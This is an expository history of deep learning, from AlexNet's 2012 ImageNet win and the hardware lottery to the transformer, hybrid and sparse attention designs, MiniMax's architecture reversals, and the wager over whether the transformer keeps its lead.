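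LeCun and his co-authors' list of MNIST results gives an idea of how much this helped. Without distorted copies, a large convolutional network that began with unsupervised training of this general kind had an error rate of 0.60 percent in 2006, while a similar network with random features had 0.89 percent in 2007. With distorted copies, the pretrained network reached 0.39 percent, practically the same as the 0.4 percent that Simard and colleagues achieved without such training. In 2010 a six-layer network without convolution reached 0.35 percent, using distorted copies and a graphics processor. These figures suggest that layer-by-layer training was most useful when examples were scarce, and that more data and faster chips could provide much of the same benefit. The method's more lasting effect may have been to persuade people that deep networks were worth trying again. *The MNIST Database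 of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research* (Deng, 2012) reported that neural networks tended to do significantly better than other classifiers on these digits.

The title of the 2006 article, *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*, did not include the phrase "neural networks" and used the name of a method that NIPS reviewers liked. The name was accurate, since the model was partly a belief network, and it is hard to establish how far anyone chose it for tactical reasons. Over the next few years the group and its allies began calling their whole approach "deep learning". Brain Canada describes deep learning as a technique that the CIFAR programme pioneered, although researchers had been trying to train networks with several layers since the 1960s.

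## How deep learning displaced its rivals after 2012

By 2012 speech laboratories were already switching to deep networks, but most computer vision researchers still doubted that a neural network could learn to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. A contest that autumn changed their minds, and within about two years most of them had switched too. Deep learning soon became the dominant method across machine learning.

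### Computer vision before 2012

A typical vision system had two stages. First, a hand-designed program turned each image into a list of numbers, called features. A classifier, often an SVM, then sorted the lists using what it had learned from data.

One popular set of features was the histogram of oriented gradients. The program divides the image into cells of, say, eight by eight pixels. At each pixel it measures how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction. It then adds up the changes in each cell within each of nine ranges of direction, so nine numbers replace 64 pixels. A cell on the edge of a table leg gives one large number, for change from left to right, and eight small ones. The numbers stay much the same if the edge moves slightly within the cell, which helps the classifier, but they leave out anything the designer did not think to measure.

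LeCun (2009) pointed out in a lecture that SVMs need a good representation of the input and a good kernel, and that researchers assumed somebody had "intelligently designed" both. In *Deep Learning & Convolutional Networks in Vision*, LeCun (2013) traced the two-stage design back to Rosenblatt's perceptron, in which fixed wiring came before the adjustable weights. His alternative was end-to-end learning, which trains the features and the classifier together.

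Hand-designed features made sense when a dataset had at most tens of thousands of labelled images, because the designer's knowledge made up for the missing examples. But they limited the value of more data, since extra images could improve only the classifier and not the features.

### LeCun's letter

LeCun and his colleagues submitted a paper on scene parsing to the 2012 meeting of CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. Scene parsing means labelling every pixel of a photograph as road, sky, person and so on. Their convolutional network learned its features from raw pixels, and by LeCun's account it beat all published results on three standard datasets and ran about ten times faster than its rivals. The reviews were hostile, and LeCun withdrew the paper. In a letter to the organisers that soon became public, he said the reviewers had counted its lack of hand-designed features against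 it. He said he would stop submitting to vision conferences until more of their reviewers took an interest in learned features.

In a prologue added in 2017 to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give a slightly different account. They say the conference rejected LeCun's paper because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Both versions come from advocates of neural networks, and the objection they describe is reasonable for people who want to understand vision as well as achieve high scores. Still, if LeCun's figures were right, benchmarks did not yet decide everything, since a record score was not enough to get a neural network paper into CVPR in 2012.

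The rejection delayed the paper by only a few months. *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (2012) appeared that June at a machine learning conference. In a pamphlet on his website, LeCun proposed changing the review process by having authors post papers in an open repository, where anyone could read the reviews. In 2012 he and Bengio founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, which people often called "the deep learning conference", according to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016). Neural network researchers now had a conference where reviewers were likely to share their standards.

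### ImageNet

ImageNet, the dataset that changed the field, came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher who did not work mainly on neural networks. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how she pursued the project for more than two years despite negative feedback, straining her research budget and her students' patience. She took the project to Stanford in 2009, and the dataset received little attention for its first couple of years.

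Li's team collected photographs from the web and paid people to label them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Koch and Peterson note that the pay was below the minimum wage, which researchers have since said they regret, and that no university could have afforded the work otherwise. Raji, Bender and colleagues write in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that ImageNet offered 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular vision benchmarks of the time. By 2012 it had over 15 million images in about 22,000 categories.

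An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories and about 1.2 million training images. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. Allowing five guesses is fairer than allowing one, since a photograph labelled "cherry" may also show a dog. Hand-designed features were still improving, but slowly. The best entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2 percent, and the best result published on the same images by 2011 was 25.7 percent.

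### What a convolution does and why graphics chips suit it

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position the computer multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results.

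Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Its output is the weighted sum of the brightness values in a patch of the image. If the brightness is 0.1 in the left and middle columns and 0.9 in the right column, the output is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. If the brightness is even, the output is 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that are darker on the left.

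AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with 363 weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The filters move four pixels at a time and produce 290,400 outputs, which takes about 105 million multiplications per image. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so a computer can do many at once. Graphics processors suit this work because they have hundreds of small processors that apply the same instruction to different numbers. They have this design because video games calculate the colour of every pixel on the screen in much the same way. The chip can also reuse the filters' weights, fewer than 35,000 in total, without fetching new ones from memory.

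### How AlexNet was built

AlexNet has eight layers of weights. Five are convolutional, and in the other three each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has 650,000 units and 60 million weights. Each convolutional layer holds at most 1 percent of the weights, but removing any of the middle ones made the network's first guess wrong about 2 percent more often. Krizhevsky and his colleagues took this as evidence that depth mattered.

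Most of the units output their total if it is positive and zero if it is negative. These "rectified linear units" have a slope of 1 for every positive total, so they do not shrink the error signal as an S-shaped curve does. In a small trial, a network of these units learned six times faster than one with S-shaped curves.

With 60 million weights, the network could easily have memorised its training images. To reduce this risk, the team cropped random 224-by-224-pixel squares from the 256-by-256 images and flipped some of them left to right, which allowed about 2,048 versions of each image. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network sees an example, so that no unit can rely on particular others being active. They did not use the layer-by-layer training that had revived interest in deep networks in 2006.

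The network was too large for one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it between two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which cost about $500 each when new. Training took 90 passes through the images and lasted five to six days. In the original article, they wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

### The result and the contests that followed

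The winning score of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, came from averaging several networks:

| Entry in 2012 | Top-5 error (percent) |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2 |
| Average of five networks | 16.4 |
| Average of seven networks, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3 |
| Runner-up | 26.2 |

The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, which used Fisher vectors to summarise how an image's local features differ from those of typical images. The extra training data slightly lowered the winner's error rate, but a single network trained without it still had an error rate eight points below the runner-up's. On the 2010 images, the network's error rate was 17.0 percent, compared with the previous record of 25.7 percent.

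Sceptics at the contest's workshop were impressed but asked whether the result would extend beyond labelling whole images. One had earlier told Hinton that only results on the field's own real-world datasets would convince its members. Within a year or two, other groups had adapted the network to object detection, in which the program must also locate each object, and set records on PASCAL VOC, an older, well-respected benchmark. This was better evidence than the contest result because people outside Toronto had obtained it on a different task.

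In 2013 most teams in the ImageNet contest used deep convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all did. The networks grew deeper, and the 2015 winner, from Microsoft, had 152 layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that by 2015 more layers, better hardware and many technical advances had cut the error rate by a further factor of three, to near human performance. Training also became much faster. *100-epoch ImageNet Training with AlexNet in 24 Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed how to spread the work over many processors.

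CVPR changed as quickly as the contest. By 2015, researchers found it hard to publish there without at least comparing their method with a convolutional network. LeCun gave a keynote at that year's meeting.

### What was new in 2012 and what was old

Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical in design to the network LeCun published in 1989. The older network had about 10,000 weights, and AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many. They conclude that deep learning took over because it could benefit from large datasets and faster computing, not because of any major intellectual advance.

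In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt the 1989 network and trained it again on similar data. The original training had taken three days on a workstation, and his took about 90 seconds on a laptop. He then added later techniques, including dropout and rectified linear units, but kept the same digit images and about the same running speed. These changes, together with longer training, removed about 60 percent of the errors. Koch and Peterson quote his conclusion that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level".

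His experiment supports that verdict about the overall design, but its 60 percent reduction in errors without any new data shows that they underrate the smaller ideas. The textbook chapter *Dive into Deep Learning's AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* treats such training techniques as one of three causes of AlexNet's success, along with the dataset and the chips.

Other deep networks had run on graphics chips and won contests before AlexNet. In the late 2000s, Andrew Ng and his students at Stanford showed that these chips could greatly speed up neural network training. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, records that his group's deep networks won their first official contests in 2009 and had won eight by 2012. The group's image network, which also ran on graphics chips, had won four contests before AlexNet won ImageNet.

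### Why the change came in 2012

Each of these earlier episodes lacked something that was present in 2012. Schmidhuber's group had suitable chips, a good network and contest wins, but vision researchers gave its contests less weight than ImageNet's. The ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 had the large dataset and the field's attention, but the leading entries used hand-designed features. In 2012 a team that had persisted with neural networks used cheap parallel chips to train one on a large labelled dataset, in a contest that its opponents trusted.

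The opponents' trust mattered because they had helped set the terms, so nobody could say that neural network researchers had picked an easy task, as vision researchers had said about handwritten digits. The persistence of a few groups mattered because training a deep network took skills that few people had in 2012. Without those groups, it might have taken several more years for anyone to build a network suited to the dataset and the chips.

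Rival methods could not make equal use of the same data and chips. An SVM that compared every pair of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would need about 720 billion comparisons. Simpler classifiers avoided these comparisons but still depended on fixed features. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, it is therefore hard to call the field's preference for hand-designed features before about 2010 a remediable mistake. It is easier to call it one in 2011, when the data and chips were available and deep networks had begun to win contests, but the delay by then was only about a year.

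### The hardware lottery

If graphics chips had suited some other method better, that method might have become dominant instead. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) warns that a good idea can look like a failure because it does not suit the available hardware and software.

One of her examples is the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He could not get parts made precisely enough to build it, and his ideas had little influence until others rediscovered them a century later. Her main example is the neural network. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the 1980s, but ordinary processors work through instructions largely one after another, which made large networks impractically slow and suited symbolic AI much better.

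Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google had made a similar complaint in 2019, in *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut*. Their example was the capsule network, a design from Hinton's group. An ordinary unit outputs one number, whereas a capsule outputs several, which can describe the position and angle of part of an object. Combining these outputs requires multiplying many small tables of numbers. The chips and software for neural networks work best on a few large tables, because popular designs need those. Barham and Isard found that capsules ran reasonably well on an ordinary processor but very inefficiently on the chips that made other networks fast. Capsule networks may not have been a good idea in any case, but researchers cannot easily find out when each experiment takes much longer than it would with a standard network.

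Chip makers also design hardware for methods that work, which is the best reply to the claim that neural networks won because they happened to suit the available chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence chip design, and that algorithms written for a future kind of chip help to create a market for it. Google began using its own neural network chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, in its data centres in 2015, after neural networks had proved themselves. In the 1980s, companies had built Lisp machines for symbolic AI, but expert systems still declined when enthusiasm faded. The match between neural networks and graphics chips also partly reflected a real merit of neural networks, which is that their computation can be spread over many processors. Any method that needed far more computation had to do this, because single processors had almost stopped getting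 faster by the mid-2000s.

Chipmakers began designing chips for neural networks only after the networks had beaten rival methods on chips built for other purposes. A method that performs badly on existing hardware cannot easily produce the results that would persuade anyone to build better hardware for it. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and she argues that increasingly specialised chips make it more expensive to explore unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her warning to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in steps. It suggests that text diffusion could lose out because chipmakers optimise for the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

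### Companies and free software

Large networks needed data and computing power, and a few companies had far more of both than any university. Google started its Google Brain laboratory in 2011, hired Hinton in 2013 and bought the British company DeepMind in 2014. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start its own laboratory. Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook) spent at least $20 billion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under its earlier name, had supplied the tests for DARPA's speech contests. Ken Church, who had since worked at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters".

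These companies published much of their research and gave away software. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook soon followed with PyTorch. With either library, a researcher only has to describe the layers of a network. The library works out the calculations for backpropagation and runs them on a graphics chip, so a student can build in an afternoon what once took months of programming. Both libraries are much less useful for growing decision trees or designing a new kind of logical reasoner.

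Bengio has explained why this openness did the companies little harm. Network designs rarely changed, and most of the commercial value lay in the companies' private data. Academics kept working on questions that interested the companies and trained future employees for them. Koch and Peterson also found that companies and elite universities produced most of the benchmarks in wide use, so the same organisations had a large part in choosing the tasks and building the systems that did best on them.

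Companies had a sensible reason to keep enlarging neural networks. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that more data and computing might bring smaller and smaller improvements, "but at least you are guaranteed" some gain, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. The first users in Arthur's second model reason in the same way when they choose the technology with the higher payoff today. Benchmarks gave academics similar incentives. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers came to treat ImageNet scores as a measure of general visual understanding, although ImageNet covered only a particular collection of objects. A method with strengths that ImageNet didn't test therefore had difficulty showing that it was good at vision.

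### The dispute over "alchemy"

In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS for a paper they had published there ten years earlier, on a faster way to train SVMs and similar classifiers. They recalled that in 2007 a "rigor police" at the conference had made them careful about what they could prove. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared current machine learning to alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy and glass-making, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. He and Recht wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would show why a technique worked.

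In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding was valuable, but argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He likened sticking to methods because they have a theory, while ignoring others that work better, to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. He blamed this attitude for leading the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite evidence that they worked.

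The digit benchmarks from around 2000 partly support LeCun's account, but SVMs were also popular for reasons other than researchers' taste for theory. His argument is less useful for understanding a field once researchers have settled on a method, because by 2017 the benchmarks, chips and software all favoured deep networks.

Rahimi and Recht did not propose going back to SVMs, and few others did. Their complaint that researchers didn't understand why their methods worked outlasted the dispute. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, presented variants of it in a 2020 paper. He offered no explanation for why they worked and attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

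## The transformer since 2017

Shazeer and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate text. Within about two years it had displaced the recurrent networks that researchers had used for language. The computation it needs rises steeply with the length of the text, so laboratories have begun to replace attention, its central operation, with less demanding operations in part of each model. One company switched to a design that needed less computation, then switched back and published its reasons, so readers can check how much the transformer's position depends on lock-in.

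### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In an attention layer, learned weights convert each list into three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, including its own. It then averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this for a whole text at once as

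Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row for each token, and d is the length of each query and key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax turns these scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for that query, so the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the text is "Anna hurt herself", and the query for "herself" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Since d is 4, each dot product is divided by 2:

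| Word | Key | Dot product | Score | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| hurt | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| herself | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the output for "herself" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.79, 0.21). Most of that output comes from "Anna", the person "herself" refers to.

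Dot products of long lists tend to be large, and without the division by √d, the softmax would give almost all the weight to one token. The softmax curve is nearly flat there, so training would make little progress. The original transformer ran eight of these operations side by side in each attention layer, each with its own weights, so that they could pick up different relations between words. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added numbers that encode each token's position.

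### Why attention replaced recurrence

A recurrent network reads one token at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and computes each new state from the previous one and the next token. The state is the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand, so the computation per token never grows. But the network has to fit everything it has read into that state, so it loses details. It also cannot process token 1,000 until it has finished token 999, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle during training. Attention does not require this sequence of steps. The whole training text is available from the start, so the chip can compare all pairs of tokens at once.

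An attention layer compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. For n tokens, each represented by a list of D numbers, it needs roughly n² × D operations, while a recurrent layer needs roughly n × D². Attention therefore needs fewer operations when the text has fewer than D tokens. Vaswani and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers, so attention needed about a tenth as many operations as recurrence on a sentence of 50 tokens, but would need about 195 times as many on a text of 100,000 tokens. This growth was not a problem in 2017, because people were using the models to translate single sentences.

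Translation systems already used attention as an addition to a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention. They scored the result with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human ones:

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Training operations for German (10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 |
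| Several copies of it combined | 26.3 | 41.2 | 180 |
| Several convolutional networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

On German translation, the small transformer beat every earlier system with about 4 percent of the computation the best of them had needed. It lost to all of them on French, where only the large transformer won. Still, the transformer beat recurrent networks on the field's own test, even though it had no existing base of users or software. In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who had helped maintain a free translation program, recalled that the transformer was obviously useful right away, though Rush had not foreseen that it would matter to the rest of machine learning.

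By 2019, according to *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019), transformers had the best results on many of the main language tasks, and researchers were trying them on image generation. A program can prepare a photograph for a transformer by cutting it into patches and treating each patch as a token. For example, a picture 224 pixels square, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. *Transformers Revolutionized AI. What Will Replace Them?* lists computer vision and robotics among the fields where transformers later improved on the best earlier results.

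In 2019 Stephen Merity, an independent researcher, tried to show that the field might have developed differently. He built SHA-RNN, a mostly recurrent network that did well at predicting text and could be trained on one GPU. The Batch's *Language Modeling on One GPU* took it as evidence that recurrent networks were still useful, but noted that a transformer with fewer weights had done better on the same task. The comparison is hard to interpret because Merity had worked alone, while much of the field had been working on transformers.

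### Cheaper kinds of attention

When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach puts this store at roughly 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights and a text of a million tokens. Texts of that length became common once people used language models as agents, which read whole codebases and take hundreds of steps. Researchers have reduced the memory required in several ways.

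Sliding-window attention compares each token only with the most recent ones, perhaps a few hundred. Sparse attention can reach any earlier token, but a first step that takes little compute selects a small number of them for comparison.

Linear attention goes back to a fixed-size memory. It drops the exponential, so a token's output is the sum of (q · kᵢ) × vᵢ over the tokens so far. In the example, this is 4 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (5, 1). Without the exponential, the computer can combine the keys and values before the query is available. It multiplies each number in a value by each number in the matching key and adds each product to the corresponding entry of a table S. Here the rows of S are (2.5, 1, 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 0, 2.5), and their dot products with the query (2, 0, 1, 0) are again 5 and 1. After a million tokens S would still contain eight numbers, and the computer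 would not need to keep the keys or values.

So linear attention is a kind of recurrent network, with S as its state, but one that a chip can train in parallel. Like other recurrent networks, it mixes all the tokens together and cannot look one up again exactly. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for one version, Lightning Attention, as

Sₜ = γ × Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

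where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that makes old tokens fade. If γ is 0.99, a token's contribution falls to 37 percent after 100 more tokens and to almost nothing after 1,000.

State space models also keep a fixed-size state, but they come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. In the versions now used for language, such as Mamba, how quickly the state fades depends on the current token, so the network can learn what to keep. A hybrid architecture combines ordinary attention layers with layers of one or more of these more efficient kinds.

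### MiniMax's two reversals

The Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-01 in January 2025, with Lightning Attention in seven of every eight layers and full attention in the eighth. Its reasoning model M1 had the same design. M2, released in October 2025, had full attention in all 62 layers. Many people asked why the company had returned to full attention, so Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, published an explanation. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* attributed the decision to weak evaluation, immature software and a defect in reasoning that had appeared only in large models.

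MiniMax's hybrid appeared to match full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including in the company's smaller trial models. In a larger model, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires linking several facts from different places. MiniMax designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses they missed. The company had hoped to save computing, but the experiments needed to find out would have used a great deal of it.

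Companies round numbers to save memory, and linear attention was more sensitive to this rounding than full attention was. M1 had run into serious precision problems during training. The available programs for running linear attention did not support prefix caching, which reuses the work done on an opening passage that many requests share. It was also unclear how to combine linear attention with speculative decoding, in which a small network drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Sun wrote that linear attention in theory needs less computation than full attention after only a few thousand tokens, and that all of these software problems seemed solvable.

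*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, includes measurements, but for a different hybrid. MiniMax had also tried replacing some of M2's full attention with sliding windows:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same with 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
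| Translating a rare language into English with the help of one book | 60 | 45 |

After further training on example tasks, full attention scored higher on fixing bugs in real software (54.7 to 50.2), but the hybrid scored higher on one search test (63.0 to 58.0).

M3 moved to sparse attention in June 2026. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes the method, which divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra network scores every earlier token against the current one, rates each block by its highest-scoring token and selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token. The main network then applies ordinary attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048. Because each block is either selected or left out, backpropagation cannot train the extra network in the usual way. Lai and colleagues instead train it to match the attention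 weights that the main network gives to the tokens in the selected blocks.

In a 109-billion-weight trial model trained from scratch, this design matched full attention on benchmarks. On texts of a million tokens, it needed 1/28 as much computation for attention and generated text 7.6 times faster. Sun co-wrote the paper.

### Which of MiniMax's reasons were lock-in

The software problems are lock-in of the kind that Arthur described. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, calls them implementation constraints rather than inherent limits of attention methods that need less computation. Full attention had good software because nearly everybody used it. Lai and colleagues write that they chose sparse attention for M3 to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. M3 keeps the ordinary keys and values, which, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, removes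 the problems with precision and prefix caching.

Weak evaluation made any new design risky. MiniMax's hybrid scored well at first because the standard benchmarks contained little that it was bad at, but it then disappointed in use. This was a different problem from the one Bourlard had complained about in speech recognition. Full attention still had an advantage, since years of use had already revealed its faults, whereas those of a hybrid might appear only after an expensive training run.

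The trouble with multi-hop reasoning looks like a real defect, because a fixed-size memory must lose some information. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. A model reads a list of items, then a number that identifies one of them, then a long stretch of filler, and must name that item at the end. Suppose the list has 1,000 items, each one of 1,000 possible words. A recurrent layer that reads the list before the number must store the whole list, which takes about 10,000 bits. If an attention layer first looks up the right item, the recurrent layer only has to carry one word across the filler, which takes 10 bits.

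Cooper and colleagues prove that for every order of the two kinds of layer there is some task on which that order needs the least memory. They trained small networks on one such task, and the order predicted to need the least memory got every answer right, while the next best got fewer than half. The result explains why mixing the two kinds can help, and why a benchmark that happens to suit one arrangement may be a poor guide to how well another works.

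Full attention also has a defect, because the computation it needs grows quadratically with the length of the input. Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles and others that this growth is unavoidable unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Better programming can therefore make attention faster, but it cannot change the rate of growth. M3 avoids the limit by skipping most of the comparisons between tokens, although its extra network still scores every pair, using much less computation.

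MiniMax's figures for sliding windows are less conclusive than they look, because the company did not train those hybrids from scratch. It took a model trained with full attention and continued its training with windows. Sun reports that the model's patterns for searching the whole text formed early in training and that later training could hardly change them. The test therefore measured how well a transformer could be converted, which put the hybrid at a disadvantage. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, found that a hybrid with sliding windows could match or beat full attention. Xiaomi's version let a token give little or no weight to any other token, whereas in the usual softmax the weights must add up to 1. Sun had denied that this constraint caused MiniMax's trouble, so the disagreement remains.

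### Fairer comparisons

To compare two designs fairly, a laboratory has to train both with the same data and methods, which few can afford at full size. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, came close to such a comparison in 2026 with Olmo Hybrid. The model has seven billion weights and largely follows the recipe of the institute's Olmo 3, but replaces the sliding-window layers with recurrent ones. It did better than Olmo 3 on standard tests. Olmo 3 already combined full and sliding-window attention, so the result favours recurrent layers over sliding-window ones but doesn't show how they would compare with full attention throughout.

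Researchers at Amazon found a cheaper way to make such comparisons. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, observe that most large trained models are transformers, so the knowledge in them is "locked to their architecture". This is a direct switching cost, because a laboratory that changes design must normally pay for all of pre-training again. Their method starts with a trained transformer and selects the attention layers that are easiest to replace, which make up half of all attention layers in the main models. It copies the old weights into new state space layers and trains each new layer to imitate the one it replaced. Finally, it trains the whole model on next-token prediction.

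Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the source model with eight billion weights, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and converting it took fewer than 150 billion, or about 0.4 percent as many. A converted model with 32 billion weights used about half as much memory as the original on long texts, generated text up to 2.3 times faster, and scored 3.8 points higher on reasoning tests. The higher score came from the extra training, not the new layers. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the unconverted transformer the same training, the two models scored within about 1 percent of each other. Hybrids with state space layers also beat those with sliding windows by at least 5.5 percent on long texts, even when the windows used two to four times as much memory. This is another reason not to conclude from MiniMax's failure with sliding windows that all hybrids fail.

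### Open models in late 2026

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, surveyed 59 model releases from 14 families up to 22 September 2026, 58 of which disclosed enough to classify:

| Period | Releases | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 (36 percent) |
| 2026, to September | 27 | 17 (63 percent) |

Tan and colleagues chose the releases by hand and did not weight them by use, so the percentages describe their sample rather than the market. They count a model as a hybrid even if it only alternates full attention with sliding windows, a much smaller change than adding recurrent layers. They also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the best-known hybrids.

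Their second comparison covers 11 leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Five of the 11 contain recurrent layers, five restrict or compress attention without recurrence, and only one, K2-Horizon, has full attention throughout. The range is wide:

| Model | Layers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer |
| Kimi K3 | three recurrent layers for each compressed-attention layer |
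| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 60 sliding-window layers and 10 full-attention layers |
| MiniMax-M3 | 57 sparse-attention layers and 3 full-attention layers |
| K2-Horizon | full attention only |

The recurrent layers in the Qwen models are Gated DeltaNet layers. Before writing a new value to its table, a layer of this type looks up what the table already returns for that key and stores only the difference. This reduces the interference that builds up in plain linear attention as values are added on top of one another. Nvidia, whose chips did much to make attention fast, uses Mamba layers in its Nemotron models, including Nemotron 3. A third version of Mamba came out in 2026.

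All 11 models can still look up individual earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues conclude that designs are becoming more varied and that recurrent and sparse layers currently complement this lookup without replacing it. They warn against crediting any model's score to its attention design, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

Much less is known about the best closed models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose little about their designs. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, from 2025, alternates sliding-window attention with full attention, which Sun found surprising. The company's stronger models may not do the same.

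### The wager over the transformer

In 2022 Sasha Rush bet Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, that the transformer would lose its lead by 1 January 2027. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on that day.

Rush bet against the transformer for two reasons. S4, an early state space model by Albert Gu, was doing well on several tasks. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, Rush also concluded that the core design had barely changed and that code from 2017 was still close to what people used. Rush wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still produce a radically different design.

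Even so, Rush told Potts in October 2022 that Frankle would probably win. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid untested designs, even if a better one exists. He also expected chipmakers to build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives even harder to explore, much as Hooker had warned. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

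Forecasters have mostly agreed that Frankle will win. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) showed a 98 percent chance in November 2025, from only 19 forecasters. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, showed 64 percent in April 2026. One trader there had stopped betting on Rush because they expected researchers to largely give up the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If that is right, the transformer will keep its place partly because researchers have stopped looking for a replacement.

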